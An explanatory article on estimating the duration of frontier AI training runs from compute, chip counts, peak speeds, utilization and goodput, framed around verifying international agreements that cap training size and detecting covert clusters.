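# How long a frontier AI training run takes on a fixed number of chips

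## The question and the basic formula

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. Large runs occupy thousands of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. How long a run lasts depends on how much arithmetic the training requires, how many chips share the work, how fast each chip is, and what fraction of that speed the run actually uses. Companies calculate this duration when they rent or buy computing capacity. Governments have a newer reason to calculate it, because several proposed international agreements on AI would cap the size of training runs.

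Suppose such an agreement exists, and a state has a known or suspected number of chips that it has not declared to the other parties. How soon could it finish training a model that the agreement forbids? *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "breakout" to mean an attempt to build superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) before anyone else can stop it. The other parties have to find and stop the training run before it finishes, so a run that takes two weeks gives them two weeks to act.

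Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, aimed to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. They think that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

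*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, one six months behind the other. In its illustrative calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheats at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheats two years in, because its computing capacity doubles every six months. That catch-up time includes research as well as training, so a single run takes up only part of it. A covert cluster, meaning a set of undeclared chips used for training in breach of an agreement, may also be unable to grow that fast. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track new chips from the factory onward, which would leave a violator with roughly the chips it already had.

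### What the chips do during a run

A language model is a mathematical function. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about 1 trillion parameters that was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main run. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 35 billion of its parameters on each token. The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on these active parameters.

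In each training step, the chips run a batch of text forward through the model to get predictions. They then work backward through the model to compute the gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. Finally, they update the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values. A run repeats this cycle tens of thousands of times or more. Because each step needs the result of the one before, the chips can't work on different steps at once. They can only divide the work within a step, and they have to combine their results before moving on, so the network between them strongly affects how long a run takes.

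*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard ways of dividing the work. In the simplest, data parallelism, each worker (a chip or group of chips) holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The workers then pool their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. In the basic version, they need to pool gradients only once per batch.

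Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across several chips. It requires much more communication because the chips exchange results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, for every small slice of the batch. Narayanan and colleagues therefore advise keeping it inside a single server, where eight or so chips share very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or server a group of consecutive layers. Passing data from one group to the next takes little communication, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of a batch and drains at the end. With *p* groups of layers and *m* slices of the batch, the idle time in the basic schedule equals (*p* − 1)/*m* of the ideal working time. Eight groups and 32 slices would add about 22%.

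Large runs combine these methods. For a model with a trillion parameters, Narayanan and colleagues split each layer over 8 chips and the stack of layers into 64 groups, so one copy of the model used 512 chips. Six copies used 3,072 chips. Microsoft AI also used expert parallelism, which places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. It kept the traffic between experts within a rack of tightly linked chips and used data parallelism between racks.

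### From operations to days

The duration of a run on a fixed chip stock is

**T = C / (N × P × U × G)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Duration of the run | Seconds; divide by 86,400 for days |
| C | Training compute, the total operations the run needs | FLOP |
| N | Chip stock, the number of chips available throughout, with no resupply | Chips |
| P | Peak speed, the maker's specified speed at a stated number format | FLOP/s per chip |
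| U | Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed spent on the model's own arithmetic while training is running | Fraction from 0 to 1 |
| G | Goodput, the share of calendar time spent on training steps that are kept | Fraction from 0 to 1 |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Work is counted in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Peak speeds here are "dense" figures, which leave out a speed-up that applies only when many of the numbers are zero.

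In this example, a model needs 10^24 FLOP and trains on 1,000 H100s working in 16-bit, with an assumed MFU of 35% and goodput of 90%.

- Peak speed of the whole stock: 1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Speed on the model's own arithmetic: 9.89 × 10^17 × 0.35 ≈ 3.46 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Averaged over the calendar, stoppages included: 3.46 × 10^17 × 0.9 ≈ 3.12 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Duration: 10^24 / (3.12 × 10^17) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days.

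Without U and G, the answer would be under 12 days. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of training on academic budgets, starts with this kind of estimate, using only total operations and specified speed. It notes that this method unrealistically assumes full utilization, so it uses measurements instead. Real values of U vary a good deal. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1, while Microsoft AI sustained about 20%.

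C and U must count the same operations, which is easy to get wrong. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that 1,024 A100s (the generation before the H100) would train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 34 days, at 140 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 45% of the A100's peak. But about a quarter of the operations they counted come from a second forward pass, which the chips perform to save memory. MFU excludes this repeated work, so it is nearer 34% here. Using the 45% with an operation count that excludes the second pass would give 25 days instead of 34.

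Microsoft AI defines goodput (G) as the ideal duration of a run divided by the actual one, and reports 90% for its main run, with 51 hours of overhead. Those figures imply a run of about three weeks. Periods of slower training accounted for 18 of the 51 hours. If an estimate already averages those periods into U, including them in G would count them twice. The error would be small here, under 4% of the run, but it could be larger on a less reliable cluster.

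The formula can also be used to estimate compute from training time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) does this for published models by multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilization, assuming 30% utilization where none was reported. A verifier could use the same calculation to set an upper limit on how much computation a suspected cluster has done so far. For example, 1,000 H100s that have existed for ten days can't have done more than ten days of arithmetic.

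Doubling the chips halves the time only if U and G stay the same. Narayanan and colleagues compared two ways of training a GPT-3-sized model as the chip count rose from 384 to 1,536. With their combination of methods, the estimated time fell from 84 days to 23, close to a fourfold speedup from four times as many chips. The other method was a form of data parallelism that spreads the stored parameters over all the chips and has to repeatedly gather them over the network. With it, the estimated time fell only from 90 days to 74, because speed per chip dropped by more than two-thirds. A value of U measured on one cluster therefore may not hold on a cluster of a different size or with a different network.

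### The run, the project and the wait for a usable model

T is the length of one continuous computation, normally the main pretraining run, in which the model learns from most of its data. Making a model takes longer than T, although people often quote T as the total time.

Other training follows the main run, and its share of the total time can be quite different from its share of the compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, reports a phase of about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, followed by 7 days of mid-training (further training on selected data) on 64 GPUs. The mid-training used roughly 12,000 of the project's 250,000 GPU-hours, or about 5%, but added 30% to the calendar time. Using more chips would presumably have shortened it.

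A project also uses compute before and after the main run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that total development compute, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run (a 90% interval). At the same efficiency, the 1,000 H100s in the example would take 45 to 149 days to do all of this, instead of 37 for the final run alone. The evidence for that range comes mostly from models of the GPT-3 era, and current practice may differ. Microsoft AI went through five major generations of its design before settling on the final one. After the main run, it trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback, and merged them into one.

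The time from acquiring chips to having a usable model is different again, since it includes getting the cluster to work and may overlap with research already under way elsewhere. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported on 22 June that Reflection, an American startup that builds open models, had secured immediate access to chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Reflection's Beam 1.0 model came out on 16 October. The interval of just under four months gives a rough idea of the scale, but it is weak evidence because Reflection also has a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius, and Beam may have trained partly or wholly on other chips.

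The relevant duration for a verifier depends on what inspectors last confirmed. If they last accounted for the chips in March, it is the full time from having the chips to having a finished model, counted from March. If they have evidence that the main run has begun, T minus the time already elapsed is a better guide.

### How large a run an agreement might forbid

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives numbers for C and N. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the amount in the earlier example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The draft describes these numbers as best guesses, open to revision.

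To track chips, the draft agreement uses the H100-equivalent, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100 at its 16-bit peak speed. Any linked or co-located set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared facility, and each party would have to submit a register of such clusters within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. The same rule would apply to any such set with more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would fall under the rule by accident.

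The two kinds of limit work together: Scher and colleagues' cap on the speed of unmonitored clusters is meant to make a forbidden run on one impractically slow. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 2 years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they describe as realistic but optimistic, and make no allowance for failures. Under the assumptions of the earlier example (16-bit, 35% MFU, 90% goodput), reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than 6 years. Most of the difference comes from the number format. The draft's counting rule does not discount 8-bit operations, so a developer who can train well in 8-bit reaches the threshold up to twice as fast.

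For 1,000 H100s, the same two sets of assumptions give training times of 12 and 37 days. This threefold range does not account for anything that would slow a covert cluster in particular.

The draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these have openly released parameters that nobody can recall. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban additional training of such models above 10^23 FLOP. A violator who started from one of them would exceed that limit with a tenth of the computation needed to exceed the limit for new models, which would take less than four days on the example's 1,000 H100s.

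## How many operations a frontier model needs

The thresholds that Scher and colleagues propose are values of C, the total operations in a run. For a language model, C depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trains on. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

**C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

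Text used twice in training counts twice toward the token count. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights in large matrices. For each token in the forward pass, the chips multiply each weight by an input number and add the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

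The backward pass takes four operations per parameter for each token. At each layer, the chips start with an error signal, which measures how a change in the layer's outputs would affect the model's error. They multiply each weight by this signal and add up the products to get the error signal for the layer below. They also multiply the signal by each weight's input from the forward pass to find how to change the weight, and add the result to a total for the batch. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Updating the weights takes a few more operations per parameter, but this happens only once per training step, and a step in a large run usually covers millions of tokens.

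The rule leaves out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the same sequence. The rule counts the operations that use attention's parameters, but not the ones that multiply the numbers representing one token by the numbers representing another, because those use no parameters.

Suppose a sequence has *s* tokens and the model represents each token with *d* numbers (the model's width). In each layer, comparing one token with all the others takes about 2*sd* operations, and combining information from them takes another 2*sd*. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is 12*sd*. A standard layer has about 12*d*² parameters, for which the rule gives 72*d*² operations per token. The operations the rule leaves out therefore equal *s*/(6*d*) of its total. Language models use only earlier tokens, so software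 that skips the unneeded half of the comparisons reduces this fraction to *s*/(12*d*).

For a model with a width of 16,384, the omitted operations would add about 4% to the estimate with sequences of 8,192 tokens and 67% with sequences of 131,072 tokens. Developers usually do most of a run on shorter sequences and lengthen them near the end, so the omission seldom changes the total by much. It matters more for narrow models, adding 17% at a width of 4,096 with 8,192-token sequences.

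### Active parameters

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under the rule.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its experts. The other experts' weights add no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. Microsoft AI's model, with 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, needed 6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run. Using all of its roughly 1 trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26, about 29 times as much. The model has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took a sixth of the operations.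 The inactive parameters still take up memory, and sending tokens to their experts adds network traffic, so a sparse design can lower utilization as well as C.

A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* uses the rule in reverse to estimate the model size that would make full use of 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that a moderately sparse model does best with about 120 tokens per active parameter. C is then 6 × 120 × (active parameters)², which gives about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 140 trillion tokens. The comment suggests that such a model would have at least 5 to 10 trillion parameters in total, but this is a loose guess, so a total parameter count alone is a poor guide to C.

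### Estimating C when the developer discloses nothing

Leading companies now rarely publish how many active parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. When these figures are missing, Epoch AI estimates the number of operations from hardware and training duration, from spending, or from benchmark scores.

The hardware method solves the duration formula for C. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels "low-precision". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that suggest OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would do about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days, so Epoch AI's figure implies that training used about a third of their theoretical output. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check that fraction, and any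 error in it causes the same percentage error in C.

Often only some of the inputs are public. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. That number isn't enough to calculate C without the run's duration, since a 120-day run would involve twice the operations of a 60-day one.

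When the number of chips or the duration of a run is unknown, its cost can be used to estimate C. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the chip's speed and utilization gives C. Epoch AI used this method, with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway, to estimate that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The result can be very imprecise when the cost is vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI could infer only that C was between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26, a ninefold range.

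Benchmark scores are less direct evidence. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true value. If the compute estimate is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, a run predicted to take 30 days could take anywhere from 14 to 66 days.

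The benchmark method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because they get more capability from each operation than the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Epoch also avoids the method for reasoning models, which use extra computation when answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest.

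An estimate of C based on a run's duration can't be used to predict that duration. Dividing 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 by the speed of 25,000 A100s at one-third utilization gives 95 days, but this matches the leaked duration only because the leak was used to estimate the FLOP. If the real run had lasted 120 days, the calculation would still give 95. Estimating C from spending has a related problem. Utilization is used once to convert chip-hours to C and again to convert C to days, so it cancels out, and the predicted duration is just the estimated chip-hours divided by the number of chips. Testing the formula requires a value of C calculated from parameters and tokens, as for Llama 3.1 405B. The GPT-4 figure can still be used to estimate how long a run of that size would take on other chips, although the result depends on the guess about utilization behind that figure.

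### What "frontier-scale" means in late 2026

In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken it, with nearly 10^27 FLOP according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article. Info Data attributes the article's numbers to Epoch AI's estimates. Training Astra took almost 50 times as many operations as training GPT-4 and more than 50 million times as many as training GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

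Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These include models that advanced the frontier of capability. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The totals include the training that follows the main run, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since the claim covers only "most" models.

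The table shows how long runs of these sizes would take on 100,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 35% MFU and 90% goodput, as in the earlier example.

| Model | Released | C (FLOP) | Basis | Days on 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | About 190 |
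| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Developer's statement | Under 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | Epoch AI's estimate | About 370 |

In late 2026, training a frontier model takes roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, though some leading models used less. Only very large sites can do such runs quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about two months at that rate and about a century on 1,000 H100s.

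The top of the range has risen quickly but unevenly. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but growth from GPT-4 to Astra was closer to threefold a year. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. McCandlish's statement is some reason to expect a number below the median, since a leading developer has mostly stayed under that threshold.

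### Better algorithms lower C

The number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls over time because researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that it falls about threefold a year.

Falling compute requirements greatly shorten the time a verifier has. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would take about a year to reach on the example's 1,000 H100s. If the requirement keeps falling about threefold each year, a run on the same chips would take 124 days if it started one year from now, 41 days if it started in two years and 14 days if it started in three.

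Reaching a fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP on those chips takes 37 days whatever the year, but the resulting model improves over time. After three years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, more than GPT-4's training used. An agreement with a fixed threshold would therefore permit steadily more capable models. Lowering the threshold to hold capability steady would give inspectors less time. McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could already miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers.

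Limits could also be based directly on a model's performance. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Reaching a given loss takes less compute as algorithms improve, so an estimate of how long a violator would take to cross such a limit would need regular updating.

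Threefold a year is an average over past progress, and the rate during a pause could be quite different. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, and a covert developer would have to run them on the same chips or rely on what others publish. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final run as training compute, and says that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

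One concern raised in the LessWrong thread is that published algorithms could put dangerous models within reach of unmonitored chips. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that openness would be safe because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit the algorithms. How serious the risk is depends on the size of the unmonitored cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten years on 1,000 H100s and about six months on 20,000. If the required FLOP fell to a third of that, the larger cluster would need about two months.

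### Starting from existing open weights

A developer who starts from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly released, doesn't have to repeat the operations that produced it. The same rule gives the operations needed for further training, counting only the new tokens. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another 1 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of what its original training took. Training an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens would take 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

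Those two runs would last about 90 days and 8 days on the example's 1,000 H100s. Both would exceed Scher and colleagues' 10^23 limit for further training, but only the run on Llama would exceed their 10^24 limit for new models. The resulting model's capability would depend heavily on the starting model and the new data, so the saving in C doesn't imply an equal saving in the time to reach a particular capability.

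## What chips deliver compared with their specification

The next two terms in the duration formula are P, the speed a chip's maker specifies, and U, the share of that speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. P is easy to look up but easy to misread. U is harder to find because few developers publish it. Recent values of U are mostly between about 20% and a little over 40%.

### Specified speeds

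A chip's peak speed is its number of cores, times the operations each core can do per clock cycle, times the cycles per second. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used this formula to check Huawei's figures for its Ascend 910B chips. Each core can do 8,704 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so 20 cores at 1.8 billion cycles per second can do 313 trillion operations per second. A chip would reach that speed only if every core did useful arithmetic in every cycle.

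The table lists dense 16-bit speeds for chips that a large stock might contain. The A100 and 910B figures come from CSET. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, the same speed as the H100. The GB300 figure comes from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Chip | Peak speed, dense 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips in a stock of 1,000 H100-equivalents |
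| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 3,170 |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 989 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia B200, GB200 | 2,250–2,500 | 2.3–2.5 | 400–440 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 440 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 0.28–0.40 | 2,470–3,530 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 800 | 0.8 | 1,240 |

One chip name can cover several products. Huawei has made at least four models of the 910B, and the fastest is over 40% faster than the slowest. The H100 NVL, a lower-power version of the H100, reaches 835 trillion FLOP/s instead of 989. "GB200" can mean one GPU or a module that carries two, so an inspector who counts each module as one GPU will count only half the GPUs.

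The 910C figure is the least certain. CSET found that Huawei had planned to double the 910B's core count but later cut the specification back to the 910B's level. However, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the 910C at about a third of the B200's speed, which fits the higher figure of 800. A 2026 Epoch AI analysis also describes the 910C as two large pieces of silicon in one package, so 800 is more likely.

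Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 3,958 in 8-bit, with an asterisk marking both as "sparse" speeds. The chip reaches these only when two of every four weights are zero and it can skip them. Developers seldom train large models this way, so the relevant peak speeds are half those listed. Using 1,979 as P would make the earlier example of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s appear to take 19 days instead of 37.

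Another mistake is to combine an 8-bit speed with a utilization measured in 16-bit. The H100's dense 8-bit speed is also 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so this gives the same 19 days. Making both mistakes gives 9 days. The error is larger with smaller formats. Epoch AI lists a 4-bit peak of 13,500 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's B300, six times the 16-bit speed in the table.

Training in 8-bit increases speed much less than the specification suggests. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia engineers report timings for two sparse models on 256 GB200s. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit raised the number of tokens processed per second by 22% for each model, although the chips' peak speed doubled. The smaller format mainly speeds up matrix multiplication, and much of the training time goes to other work. It is simplest to keep P at the 16-bit peak and treat 8-bit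 training as raising U by about a fifth.

### H100-equivalents in practice

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, calculates H100-equivalents from dense 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit ones. This usually makes little difference, because halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's speed. One exception is the H800, for which Denain and Wu use an 8-bit speed of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s. An H800 would therefore count as 0.76 of an H100 by 8-bit speed, but as a full H100 by 16-bit speed.

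Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents measure chips' specified speed. This can be a poor guide to usefulness, as Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, shows. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, and it is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The measure suits training better, since training depends more on arithmetic.

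Chip specifications probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do in training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, made up of 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI expects these chips to deliver less than that figure implies, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia. Applying an MFU measured on H100s to Horinger would therefore probably underestimate how long a run takes.

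### What MFU measures

For a language model, MFU is

**U = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (N × P)**

The operations per token are about six per active parameter. The tokens per second are for the whole stock, measured while training is running.

Nvidia's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s at 1,412 tokens per second per chip. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes 2.2 × 10^11 operations and each chip does 313 trillion useful operations per second. That is 32% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The test used 8-bit arithmetic, so it is also correct to report the speed as 16% of the 8-bit peak.

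The engineers report 368 trillion operations per second, or 37% of the 16-bit peak. They count about 17% more operations per token than the rule of six does, probably because they include attention and an extra layer that predicts further tokens. Either percentage works if C is based on the same count, so an estimate that calculates C from parameters and tokens with the rule of six should use 32%.

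Unlike model FLOPs utilization (MFU), hardware FLOPs utilization counts repeated operations. Narayanan and colleagues' figure of 45% for GPT-3 also counts them. When the chips repeat the whole forward pass, MFU is three-quarters of hardware utilization.

Monitoring software often also shows "GPU utilization", the percentage of time that a chip is running at least one program. This has little to do with either measure, because a chip counts as busy even when it is waiting for data from other chips or using only a few of its cores. GPU utilization can be close to 100% while MFU is 20%, so a verifier who mistook it for MFU would overestimate a run's progress about fivefold.

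### Where the missing speed goes

Part of the loss happens inside each chip. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so to stay at peak speed it has to do about 295 operations at 16-bit precision for every byte it reads. Multiplying large matrices meets this requirement because the chip uses each number it reads many times. Other steps, such as rescaling the outputs of a layer, do only a few operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

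Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the execution time in the dense Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in the sparse DeepSeek-V3. MFU could not exceed those percentages even if every multiplication ran at peak speed. In practice the multiplications run slower than that, particularly in models with many small experts, whose matrices are too small to occupy a whole chip.

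Chips can also run out of memory. In a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, the intermediate results that a chip keeps for the backward pass can exceed 130 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80. The developer then has to recompute some results, move them to slower memory or split the model over more chips, all of which slow training.

Communication adds to training time when the chips have nothing else to do while they wait for it. Good software sends one set of results while the chips calculate the next. This is difficult with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends every token to its experts and back in each expert layer but does little arithmetic per token to fill the wait. Without optimization, this traffic can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when the experts are spread over several servers.

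Sending data also uses some of the chip's cores. Reflection found that one routine for rescaling layer outputs occupied so many cores that communication stalled. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

Giving each chip two smaller groups of layers instead of one large one halves a pipeline's idle time but requires more communication. The groups also have to take equal time, because the others wait for the slowest. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers that take different amounts of time, plus the extra prediction layer, so Nvidia's engineers assigned layers to groups by hand. They put three faster layers in the first group, while most groups got two slower ones.

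In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts rarely get equal shares of the tokens. If the busiest chip receives 25% more than the average, the expert computation takes 25% longer and the other chips wait. Nvidia's benchmarks avoid this loss by forcing an even distribution, which a real run can only approximate. Choosing experts and sorting tokens for them takes about another 9% of a layer's time, even after optimization.

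Small delays on one machine can hold up thousands of others. Python, the language that controls most training software, pauses now and then to clear unused memory. Reflection turned off these automatic pauses and made all its processes clear memory together every 50 steps. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a faulty connection inside a server drops to less than a twelfth of its normal speed without reporting an error, so training continues but more slowly.

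### Long contexts

MFU usually falls when developers train on longer sequences. *EngGPT2* reports 21% for its main run and 14% for its long-context phase. For its later training phases, Reflection reports 13.7% with sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000.

Part of this drop can come from how developers count operations. Reflection's MFU, like the rule of six, leaves out the attention operations that grow with sequence length, but these made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in Reflection's main run.

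Nvidia's tests of the sparse model Qwen3-235B on GB300s show how large the effect can be. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, each chip processed 6,583 tokens and did 974 trillion operations per second, including attention. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, each chip processed only 1,556 tokens per second but did 1,150 trillion operations per second. An MFU based on the rule of six, which leaves out attention, would be three-quarters lower in the second test even though the chips did more arithmetic. An estimate for a run with a lot of long-context training needs to count this slowdown once, by using either an operation count that includes attention or the lower MFU.

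### Reported values

The highest well-known MFU for a large run dates from 2024, when ByteDance reported 55.2% after it used its MegaScale system to train a dense model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. Llama 3.1, also dense, reached about 40%.

Recent sparse models have done about half as well. EngGPT2, with 3 billion active parameters, averaged 21% on up to 512 A100s, although its best stretches reached 31%. Microsoft AI sustained about 20%, and Reflection's main run settled at a similar level. The three developers differ greatly in size and used between a few hundred and several thousand chips, so one team's mistakes are unlikely to explain the low numbers.

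Nvidia's benchmarks roughly show what specialists can achieve with these models under favourable conditions. The percentages below use the rule of six, with 22 billion active parameters for Qwen3-235B and a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for the GB200. For the GB300, they use a peak of 2,250 to 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, because Reflection's figure of 2,250 is for one particular version of the chip.

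| Model | Chips | Format | Tokens per second per chip | MFU against 16-bit peak | MFU against the format's own peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100s | 16-bit | 2,132 | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200s | 16-bit | 5,100 | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200s | 8-bit | 6,212 | 33% | 16% |
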